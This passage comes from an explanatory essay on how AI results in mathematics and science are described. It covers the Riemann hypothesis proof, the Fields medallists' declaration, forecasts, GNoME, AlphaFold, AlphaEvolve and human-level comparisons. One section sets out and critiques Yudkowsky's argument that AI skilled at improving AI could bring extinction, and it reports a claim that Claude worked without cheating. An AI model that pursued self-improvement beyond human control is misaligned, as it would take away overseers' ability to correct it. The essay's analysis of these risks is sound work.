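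The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) raise another objection in *After Math*, arguing that the comparison makes mathematics look like a game that a machine can win. The result is enough in chess, but they say that a mathematical answer is not yet a solution, even when a computer has certified it, because a solution must also give people ideas they can understand and use. They compare an answer without such ideas to the "42" that a computer gives as the meaning of life in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

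The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "solution". De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof secures certainty, and they call it a genuine and important contribution. Their objection is about significance, not what AI can do. On significance, they have a good case against the Deep Blue analogy, because Deep Blue's moves could win without anyone understanding them.

### Proofs that nobody could read

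The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Its proof is the best-known one that people could not check by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to confirm that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest map needing a fifth colour. Some mathematicians refused to accept the result as a proof. In 1997 another team published a version with 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that he had verified the whole argument in a proof-checking language.

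With the Riemann hypothesis, these events took days and came in a different order. Formal verification came first, within a day, and the much shorter version followed four days later. Critics in 1976 could reasonably worry that the program had a bug. In 2026, several programs written by different people accepted the same proof, so the old dispute over validity barely recurred.

The two proofs also seem to be long for different reasons. Appel and Haken understood their strategy and left many similar cases to the machine. Tao (2026), a Fields Medal winner, writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that on a very early look Alpöge's proof appears to use the full power of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of work linking number theory to symmetry. If this is right, the proof contains far more ideas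 than a list of cases would. Comparing it to the four-colour theorem would then mislead people about what mathematicians may eventually learn from it, although the comparison fairly reflects how some of them felt in the first week. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said that the object of mathematics is the question "why?", and that "this doesn't answer it at all."

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem supports a more hopeful comparison. Under the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles worked on it for seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof in June 1993. Within months reviewers found a gap, which Wiles closed in September 1994 with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

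The reason for the gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does not apply to the Riemann proof, though people who remember that gap will expect another. Wiles wrote for human readers, who accept an argument with small steps left out, and one of those steps can contain a mistake. A Lean proof includes every step. Fermat's Last Theorem now has a Lean proof too. Anthropic reports that Claude agents translated the proof into Lean in eleven days in August 2026, and that the people involved wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

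The history of Wiles's methods is more useful. He proved part of a conjecture that links two very different kinds of mathematical object, and other people extended his techniques until four of them proved the rest by 2001. Today those techniques matter more to number theorists than Fermat's equation does. They spread because experts could read Wiles's papers. One of the four, Brian Conrad, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, said that once people understand the proof it could rank among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results". These two remarks, both from Romero's collection, are compatible. The Riemann proof will resemble Wiles's if people use its methods to prove other things.

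Tao expects that to take some time, but he points out that in this case there is at least a human author to ask.

### Is solving a famous problem only a proxy?

When Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, everyone could assume that somebody now understood the problem. Ten weeks before the Riemann announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners argued that AI had broken this link between solving a problem and understanding it. Tao posted their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), on his blog, and it collected more than 7,000 signatures within days.

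The medallists take the purpose of mathematics to be conceptual understanding, and famous problems are landmarks for measuring how much mathematicians understand. In the past, a solution was a sure sign of new insights and methods, which other people spent years simplifying for textbooks. AI companies treat the problems as a benchmark and rush to announce solutions. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

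De Toffoli and Duede explain why a proof used to be evidence of understanding. No mathematician could have written an enormously complicated proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. AI proofs differ in this important respect from every earlier milestone in mathematics. Calling an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis "another Fermat" is right about the difficulty, but it wrongly suggests that someone already understands why the theorem is true on the day the proof is released.

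Tao (2026) had given an example in a thread about the fluid-flow problem on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its solution. He wrote that the problem was valuable for the mathematics that people might develop while solving it, and that its importance had never been practical, because engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well and know the limits of their methods. He feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would contaminate the problem as a source of further advances.

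In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not digested. That is true, but somebody understood each part of the classification when it was new. In the other response, the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but asks why universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish. His complaint about hypocrisy is fair, but it does not refute the medallists' argument.

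Doğan's better reply is to question the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems while remaining limited in other respects. If AI also learns to explain its proofs, understanding will still follow, after a delay. Events in November partly support this. Sernau's team used Claude to cut the Riemann proof to less than a two-hundredth of its length in five days. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy AI assistance, wrote a proof about a related set of fluid equations that Tao describes as human-readable. But most mathematicians can't learn anything from 76,000 lines of Lean, and Rubinstein's guide still has its thirteen gaps. The medallists were right about these proofs as they first appear, but nobody knows yet how understandable the Riemann proof will be in a year.

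Open problems also train people, and the declaration includes a concern about students. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with cubes, unaware that Leonhard Euler had dealt with that case two centuries earlier. He failed, but he discovered a pattern. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 have differences 3, 5, 7, and those have differences 2, 2. Taking differences repeatedly also turns cubes into a row of sixes, and nth powers into a row of n! (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n). So people can still learn from working on a solved problem if they don't know the solution. Professional researchers are in a different position because they look for unsolved problems.

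The Clay Mathematics Institute will soon have to make an official decision about AI proofs. In 2000, it offered $1 million for each of seven "Millennium" problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, says that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided what to do (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). De Toffoli and Duede note that the institute's stated reasons for wanting proofs include understanding as well as certainty.

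### The atom before nuclear power

Yates grants that the proof won't produce a magical new technology, but he also suggests that its practical importance may be like that of understanding the atom's structure before nuclear power existed.

Ernest Rutherford proposed the atomic nucleus in 1911. Chemists discovered in 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split, and in 1954 a nuclear power station first supplied electricity to a grid. Someone who had dismissed the nucleus as useless in 1912 would have been badly wrong, so this example is enough to show that a discovery with no use now may have one later. Yates says only that we cannot always foresee the applications of a deep discovery.

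The comparison with Rutherford's discovery of the nucleus gives much less support to the idea that the Riemann proof is likely to be useful. The nucleus was a surprise, and physicists could do new things once they knew about it. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and had proved hundreds of results that depend on it. Anyone who wanted to build something on that assumption could have done so in 1990, so any practical gain will have to come from the methods of the proof. The comparison also suffers from selection bias, because people remember the atom for leading to power stations and forget the discoveries that led to nothing of the kind.

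Number theory offers a closer comparison. In 1940 G. H. Hardy wrote with some satisfaction that nobody had found a warlike use for it. In 1977 three computer scientists used prime numbers to design an encryption method that later protected bank payments and military messages. The mathematics they needed was two centuries old. This example supports Yates, and it also gives an idea of how long it can take before mathematics is put to practical use.

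### The canary and the uranium

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, drew a much more alarming conclusion. He called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and likened the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at that level is not weapons-grade, he wrote, but the process that produced it might take it further. Written out in steps, his post, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, argues as follows:

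1. Over three decades people named the Riemann hypothesis, in advance, as the mathematical result that would warn of dangerously advanced AI.
2. With earlier results one could suspect that AI was picking off famous problems that happened to be easy for it. A problem named in advance removes that suspicion.
3. The methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test.
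4. Making AI better at making AI is something people can definitely test.
5. So AI that threatens extinction may arrive soon, at a time nobody can predict.

There is some evidence for the first step. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 he would not want to meet an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Snider (2026) says in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that Yudkowsky had named such a proof as a dangerous threshold. But "three decades" is harder to document. Williams mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI turns the solar system into a giant computer to work on the hypothesis. That example is about an AI pursuing a goal without restraint, and it would work with any hard problem. Memory is unreliable here too. Häggström intended to cite a 2019 essay by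 the blogger Scott Alexander as another early mention of Riemann, but found on checking that it was about a different problem, P versus NP.

The second step is a good one because milestones chosen afterwards can mislead. OpenAI's October results covered whichever of thousands of problems its model succeeded on, while Alpöge and Claude solved the one people had already been pointing to. One could still object that if AI solved it early, it may have been easier than people thought. Nate Soares, who like Yudkowsky warns of extinction from AI, accepted this and replied that finding much more efficient ways to build AI may also turn out to be easier than expected. His reply shows that such a surprise is no reason for comfort, but it doesn't show that AI research *is* easier than expected. If human intuitions about what is difficult for machines are unreliable, other tasks could turn out harder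 than they look.

The rest of the argument depends on whether skill at mathematics carries over to AI research. Williams considers the possibility that it doesn't carry over far, and that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky can grant that, since his argument requires progress only in AI research, much of which is mathematics and programming. Häggström argues that mathematical ability has much in common with skill at AI research, as do software engineering and computer security, the other two areas of rapid progress in the past year.

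A stronger objection is that some parts of AI research lack the quick, reliable tests available in mathematics. A program can check Claude's proof with little computing and practically no chance of error, and Claude can then try again. Some AI research is like this, such as making a piece of code run faster. Other tests are slow and expensive. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers may have to train a model with it, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. There is no definite test for deciding which question is worth the computing time. The fourth step is therefore true of only some of the work, and the overall speed may depend on the slow part. The argument makes faster AI progress more likely, but it doesn't show how much faster.

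A canary in a mine breathes the same air as the miners, and carbon monoxide poisons it first, so its collapse warns them that the gas is already there. For an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis to be a similar warning, one underlying ability would have to produce both the proof and the danger, which the third and fourth steps are meant to establish. Miners also knew from experience what followed a bird's collapse, but nobody has seen what follows such a proof.

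The uranium comparison in Yudkowsky's post implies, without spelling it out, that a company at 15% enrichment has already done nearly nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90%. Early enrichment is by far the harder part because it means removing a huge quantity of the unwanted isotope. Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. Assuming the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, producing one kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units starting from natural uranium and about 24 starting from uranium at 15%.

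Nobody has evidence that AI is nine-tenths of the way to anything. Uranium enrichment has a single measurable scale and a known process for moving uranium from one end to the other. A company that can reach 15% with centrifuges can certainly reach 90% with more of them. Yudkowsky's claim about AI is weaker, since he says only that the process may generalise. Readers who picture the centrifuges will feel surer of the conclusion than his argument justifies. The comparison illustrates his fear, but the evidence for it has to come from AI systems. The most direct evidence would be AI that finds better ways to train AI, with few ideas from people and gains that hold up in large models.

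Snider accepts that AI may soon make similar leaps in AI research but disputes that the proof is bad news. He says Claude worked for weeks on a task a person had set, without cheating or straying from it. He concludes that similar models might help make AI safe. His evidence is mostly the lack of news reports of misbehaviour. One reader replied that making a superintelligent AI safe could be much harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

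### How the proof moved forecasts

Whatever people compared it to, the proof came much sooner than almost anyone had forecast.

| Source of the forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, in July 2026 | A solution in the 2040s |
| Tao, about a month before the announcement | An AI-assisted proof perhaps in 2050 |
| Metaculus, days before the announcement | A solution in 2035 |
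| Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions | A 10% chance of a solution to any further Millennium problem by the end of 2026 |

Mowshowitz adds that the Metaculus figures are slightly unfair to forecasters because many do not keep their predictions up to date. He also reports that Claude, in one conversation, put the chance of a proof within about 40 days at 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude did not consider that somebody might be asking because the proof already existed.

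In August, Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model failed, but on a related question about the zeros it raised a known lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* stated that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof. Both statements may have been correct, since Alpöge's timeline starts from a different result in October. But they described only how far one approach had got, not how quickly AI would find another, and a reader who took them as a forecast would have been wrong within three months.

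After the announcement, the implied chance that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from about 5% to over 50% within days on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet real money. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

The size of that change is easier to see in odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1:

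change in odds = (1/1) ÷ (1/19) = 19

To justify the rise, a rational trader who started at 5% would have to think the week's news was about 19 times as likely if somebody settles P versus NP by 2028 as if nobody does. A proof about prime numbers is probably not such strong evidence. Mowshowitz called the rise an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low and had no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. He was more confident that the market's 16% chance of a verified solution before the end of 2026, then 37 days away, was too high.

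But the Riemann proof was not the only news. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson described in a blog post that week, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP versus VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, and had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid of two rows, (a, b) and (c, d), they are:

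determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The determinant and the permanent look almost the same, but a computer can quickly work out the determinant of a large grid of numbers. The new proofs show that no method using only a modest number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of such a grid. This does not settle P versus NP, which most experts consider harder, but it is much closer to that problem than any result about primes. A sensible trader might have adjusted their position slightly after the Riemann proof and much more after these proofs three days later.

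The figures of 5% and over 50% cannot separate the effects of the two announcements, because one comes from before both and the other from after. Prices from 21 and 22 November would help, because traders then knew about the Riemann proof but not yet about VP ≠ VNP. Those prices would still reflect only the effect of the proof itself, not how much hearing it called a canary or a Move 37 changed anyone's forecast.

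## Years of work saved and decades a problem stood open

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". A reader needs no history to follow this comparison, and the number makes it look like a measurement. An equivalence claim of this kind comes from a division:

years of work = number of results ÷ number of results people produce in a year

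An estimate of the years of work saved means little unless the new results are the same kind as the old ones. It also assumes that people would have continued at the same rate, that they would eventually have produced all of these results, and that each result is worth as much as the average past one.

### GNoME's 800 years

GNoME is a neural network that predicts whether an arrangement of atoms is stable, meaning that it won't break down into other compounds with lower energy. Slower physics calculations check the predictions and supply new training data. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) doesn't explain the figure of 800 years, but its other numbers give roughly the same result. The announcement credits earlier computational methods with 28,000 new materials in the previous decade, or 2,800 a year. At that rate, GNoME's 2.2 million materials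 would have taken 786 years.

This division mixes two standards. The 28,000 crystals are stable, while the 2.2 million looked stable when compared with previously known materials. Only 380,000 of those are still stable when also compared with the rest of the list, and dividing that number by 2,800 gives 136 years.

The rate is also a problem because it comes from researchers who were already using computers, and such researchers tend to get faster. Suppose, for illustration, that their output had grown by 5% a year.

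| Crystals counted | At a steady 2,800 a year | If output grows 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 2.2 million | 786 years | 76 years |
| The 380,000 most stable | 136 years | 42 years |

Chemists have to judge whether each prediction is worth as much as a past discovery. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) looked through the first 250 entries in one GNoME database and ten random entries from the full list of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

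Their main complaint is that GNoME's list includes compounds in which nearly interchangeable elements have separate, fixed positions in the crystal. One such compound contains terbium and samarium, metals with similar atoms. In a real sample the two would almost certainly mix at random, producing a variant of a structure chemists already know. The physics calculations miss this because they treat the crystal as if it were at absolute zero, where heat does not shuffle the atoms. Cheetham and Seshadri also counted more than 18,000 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which are highly radioactive. Together these make up about 11% of the list.

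All ten of the random entries matched structures in an existing database, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of the full list had entirely new structures, a random ten would still contain none about 6% of the time. A new compound can also have a familiar structure, and chemists would still count it as a discovery. Cheetham and Seshadri expect the list to contain some striking compounds and think the underlying method is sound.

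The best evidence that GNoME works is that other laboratories had made 736 of the crystals it predicted by the time of the announcement, but they did so without its help. PYMNTS's *Google AI Discovers 800 Years’ Worth of Industrial Materials in One Click* called the predicted crystals industrial materials, although nobody had shown that more than a few of them were useful.

### AlphaFold's billion years

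AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Demis Hassabis, who heads the company, likened its work on 200 million proteins to "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", according to the University of Cambridge. That is five years per protein, roughly the length of a doctorate.

Some structures took that long to measure, but Google DeepMind (2022) said it usually took "many months or years". At six months each, the total falls to 100 million years. In November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described the same predictions as worth "hundreds of millions of years" of experiments.

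Hassabis's years are also in a different unit from GNoME's. He counted years of work by one student at a time, while the 800 years were calendar years for a whole field. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, was adding about 14,000 a year in the early 2020s. At that pace, the world's laboratories would need a little over 14,000 years to produce 200 million structures. Someone who hears both claims could easily conclude that AlphaFold achieved a million times as much as GNoME, but most of the difference comes from the choice of unit.

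Nobody would have measured the shapes of all 200 million proteins, because evolution produces families of similar proteins, and biologists often work out one member's shape from a relative's. In 2023 Inigo Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues sorted AlphaFold's predictions by shape and found about 2.3 million groups with more than one member. Measuring one protein from each group, at five years apiece, would take 11.5 million years, about a hundredth of what Hassabis claimed.

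AlphaFold predicts protein structures rather than measuring them. It gives each part of a structure a confidence score, and some parts score too low to be of much use.

What people have done with AlphaFold is more informative than any of these totals. According to the University of Cambridge, two million researchers use it and papers have cited it more than 30,000 times. AlphaFold's great advantage is that its database probably already contains the few structures a biologist typically needs. If it had spared every user a five-year measurement, it would have saved ten million years. Even that is too high, because many of them would have managed without a structure rather than try to measure one. AlphaFold is very useful, but a billion years is a bad estimate of the time it has saved.

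### Fifty-six years since Strassen

A result can also be expressed in years by giving the age of the problem. In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a computer program and automatic tests select the best versions to develop further. It produced a program that found a new way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. R&D World quotes the company as calling this "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting".

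The ordinary method of multiplying two four-by-four matrices uses 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Since a four-by-four matrix is a two-by-two arrangement of two-by-two blocks, applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, while AlphaEvolve's algorithm takes 48. Whether that was the first improvement depends on what the words "in this setting" cover.

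| Year | Found by | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Shmuel Winograd | 48 | Only if ab = ba for all entries |
| 1969 | Volker Strassen | 49 | Everywhere |
| 1970 | Abraham Waksman | 46 | Only if ab = ba, and one can divide by 2 |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system | 47 | Only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| 2024 | Igor Kaporin | 48 | Complex numbers |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers |
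| 2025 | Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, starting from AlphaEvolve's algorithm | 48 | Wherever one can divide by 2 |

MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post written the week after the announcement, explains why the two oldest rivals don't count. Winograd's method depends on an identity:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The left side needs two multiplications. The right side has three, but the last two each use entries from only one matrix, so a program can calculate them once and reuse them throughout the grid. The total is 8 + 8 + 32 = 48. Expanding the right side produces b₂a₂ where the left side has a₂b₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers but usually not for matrices. To multiply large matrices quickly, a program splits them into blocks and applies the same method to the blocks, then to blocks within those. Winograd's method, unlike Strassen's,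 can't be used this way because the blocks are themselves matrices.

Kaporin's algorithm is a more serious rival. The abstract of his *Finding Complex-Valued Solutions to the Brent Equations* (2024) gives a method for four-by-four matrices with 48 "active" multiplications, which he found with a numerical search and no language model. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026), treat it as the same type of algorithm as AlphaEvolve's. On their account, AlphaEvolve equalled a record from the year before.

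AlphaEvolve did find a different algorithm that was better to build on. Moran and colleagues proved that no change of coordinates can rid Kaporin's algorithm of complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1 and take more computation to multiply. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed them from AlphaEvolve's algorithm with such a change. Their version also addresses the computer scientist Ernest Davis's doubt that an algorithm for complex numbers would be much use for ordinary ones.

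"First improvement in 56 years" is also misleading because, before AlphaEvolve's result in 2025, mathematicians had already found methods that are much faster in theory than Strassen's. For an n × n matrix, the work grows as n^2.807 with Strassen's method, n^2.792 with AlphaEvolve's, and n^2.371 with the best known method, though the last is faster only for matrices far too large to arise in practice.

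AlphaEvolve's gain over Strassen also has a cost in additions. Dumas and colleagues needed 315 other operations alongside the 48 multiplications. By October 2026 a larger team had reduced these to 204, as Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, report. Their figures for large matrices allow a comparison with a well-optimised version of Strassen's method:

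Strassen: about 5.73 × n^2.8074 operations

48 multiplications, 2025 version: about 10.84 × n^2.7925

48 multiplications, 2026 version: about 7.38 × n^2.7925

The newer method starts to need less computation than the older one when a matrix has about four billion billion rows for the 2025 version, or about 24 million for the 2026 version. Even 24 million is far more than in almost any matrix people multiply. Converting the matrices into another form first reduces the computation for both methods and could lower the threshold to a few thousand rows, not counting the computation for the conversion. According to MaplePrimes, the ordinary method is usually fastest in practice because it uses a computer's memory well.

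Retellings have exaggerated the result. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the old record as "attempted by countless mathematicians without success". Researchers did search for better algorithms for small matrices, but nobody seems to have counted how many worked on this one. Kaporin's and AlphaEvolve's algorithms appeared within about a year of each other, which suggests that part of the 56-year wait was for faster computers and better search methods. A problem's age is evidence of its difficulty only if many capable people kept working on it with adequate tools.

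### Two announcements about Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. Some became famous, while others appeared in a single paper and attracted little attention. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website and marks each one as open or solved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, posted that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, all of them open for decades. Bloom, who maintains the list of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. The search was useful, but the decades were irrelevant to what GPT-5 had achieved, because other people had solved the problems long before.

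The second announcement concerned the famous problem of placing n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs, and a carefully scaled square grid gives somewhat more. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better than the grid. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…*.

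The two announcements were superficially similar, since both came from OpenAI and claimed solutions to long-standing Erdős problems. Anyone who remembered the first had good reason to wait for outside checks of the second. But it would have been wrong to assume that OpenAI had found another old paper. The October claim failed because the proofs already existed, whereas the second problem was so well known that an earlier disproof could hardly have gone unnoticed. The October episode showed that an OpenAI executive had announced a result carelessly, but it was poor evidence of what a different model could prove seven months later.

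Age is also better evidence of difficulty for this problem than for the ten in October, because generations of specialists worked on it. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number of pairs can't grow faster than n^(4/3), and nobody improved on that exponent in the following 40 years. But results like theirs limit how many pairs are possible. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so probably fewer looked for an arrangement that would disprove it. Such an arrangement may therefore have been easier to find than the 80 years suggest.

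### A counterexample anyone can check

A similar caution applies to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns rules that move points around using polynomials, expressions built by adding and multiplying. One such rule in two dimensions is

(x, y) → (x, y + x²)

Another polynomial rule undoes it, by subtracting the square again: (u, v) → (u, v − u²). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks space near each point. It comes from the rates at which each output changes with each input, which for this rule gives

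1 × 1 − 0 × 2x = 1

The determinant is 1 everywhere, so the rule bends the plane without changing areas. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial rule undoes the original one.

Mathematicians tried for decades to prove the conjecture, and several of them published proofs that turned out to be wrong. By July 2026 a counterexample from work with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can follow the check, which is to calculate the determinant and then confirm that the rule sends two different points to the same place, so that no other rule can undo it.

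A counterexample can be easy to check but hard to find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the example is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force, or trying one possibility after another. This is better evidence of difficulty than the 87 years the conjecture stood open, because it concerns what finding the example required. It also counts strongly against the least impressive explanation, that a fast computer simply tried everything.

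### What to report instead

Each of the disputed claims has a plainer version that keeps the achievement and drops the years.

| Claim | Fairer statement |
|---|---|
| GNoME produced 800 years of knowledge | GNoME predicted 380,000 stable crystals, many of them probably variants of known ones, and other laboratories had independently made 736 |
| AlphaFold did a billion years of doctoral work | AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins, with varying confidence, and two million researchers use it |
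| AlphaEvolve made the first improvement in 56 years | AlphaEvolve matched a 2024 record with a different algorithm, which people then adapted to ordinary numbers |
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that a website listed as open |

A report should also give the number of attempts. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) complained that Google DeepMind had described the 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve beat the best known answer but not the 37 or more on which it didn't. He also asked how much human time and computing went into both. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) later met part of this request in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, reporting that AlphaEvolve, given 67 problems, rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. OpenAI's October 2026 figure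 of 372 results from about 4,000 problems is also useful because it includes the number of attempts.

The size of an improvement matters as well. In one of its 13 successes, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The proven upper limit was 868. A reader who learns only that AlphaEvolve advanced a problem Isaac Newton argued about will imagine something much bigger than one extra sphere. A small gain can contain an important idea, but Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* warns that more computing power alone might beat the 48-multiplication record, "yielding no mathematical insight".

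If a report mentions a problem's age, it should add who worked on the problem, how recently, and whether they were trying to prove or refute the statement. For the unit distance conjecture, these details make the result more impressive than "open since 1946" does. For the ten problems in October, checking those details would have prevented the announcement.

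## Comparing AI with people: PhDs, schoolchildren and IQ scores

Claims about years of work describe what an AI system has produced, while comparisons with people describe the system itself in terms of a kind of person, an age or a test score. Company heads call their models "PhD-level", essayists call them smart high-schoolers, and websites rank them by IQ. These descriptions quickly give people an idea of what a model can do, but that idea includes many abilities that nobody has tested.

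### Where the yardsticks come from

In his essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) made the best-known comparison of successive AI models to people of increasing age. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made a similar comparison in an interview the same month. Sam Altman, who runs the company, made another when he launched GPT-5 in August 2025.

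| Model | Aschenbrenner | Murati | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Preschooler | – | – |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Elementary schooler | Toddler | High-school student |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Smart high-schooler | Smart high-schooler | College student |
| The next step | Better than PhDs | PhD-level "for specific tasks" | PhD-level expert in anything |

Different people have compared GPT-3 to a toddler, a schoolchild and a teenager. Altman said he was describing what it felt like to talk to each model, and the other comparisons seem to be impressions too.

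Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better methods added another half, for a combined tenfold increase every year. Including gains from turning chatbots into agents, he forecast that another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler on his ladder should arrive by 2027. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* explains that such a jump would probably lead to models that outperform people with doctorates. A critique in Lawfare called the high-schooler comparison the essay's first leap of faith, because the rest of the argument starts from it.

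The ladder described models poorly even at its first rung. GPT-2 wrote whole paragraphs of grammatical English, which no four-year-old can do, but a four-year-old can recognise a dog and remember breakfast. A high-schooler can also do nearly everything a preschooler can, but progress from one model to the next isn't cumulative in that way. The ladder worked better as a forecast. Models now prove theorems that defeated generations of mathematicians, and Aschenbrenner expected that kind of progress when many people did not.

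The "PhD-level" comparison began as a more careful claim. In September 2024 OpenAI tested its model o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The model got about 78% right, and experts with doctorates got about 70%. OpenAI said this meant o1 was better at some problems that a PhD should be able to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD in all respects. Eleven months later Altman made the comparison without that qualification.

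An IQ score looks more scientific than either. It gives a person's position among other people:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average score) / standard deviation

The writer Maxim Lott regularly gives chatbots a puzzle test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136, above about 99% of people. On a similar test that had never been online it scored 116, above about 86%. The gap suggests that the first score was higher partly because o3's training data included the puzzles or discussions of them.

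The most ambitious comparison comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He imagined a future AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

### From one test to many abilities

Written out as an argument, a human yardstick has three steps:

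1. The model scores as well on a hard test as a person with a doctorate.
2. People who score that well usually have many other abilities.
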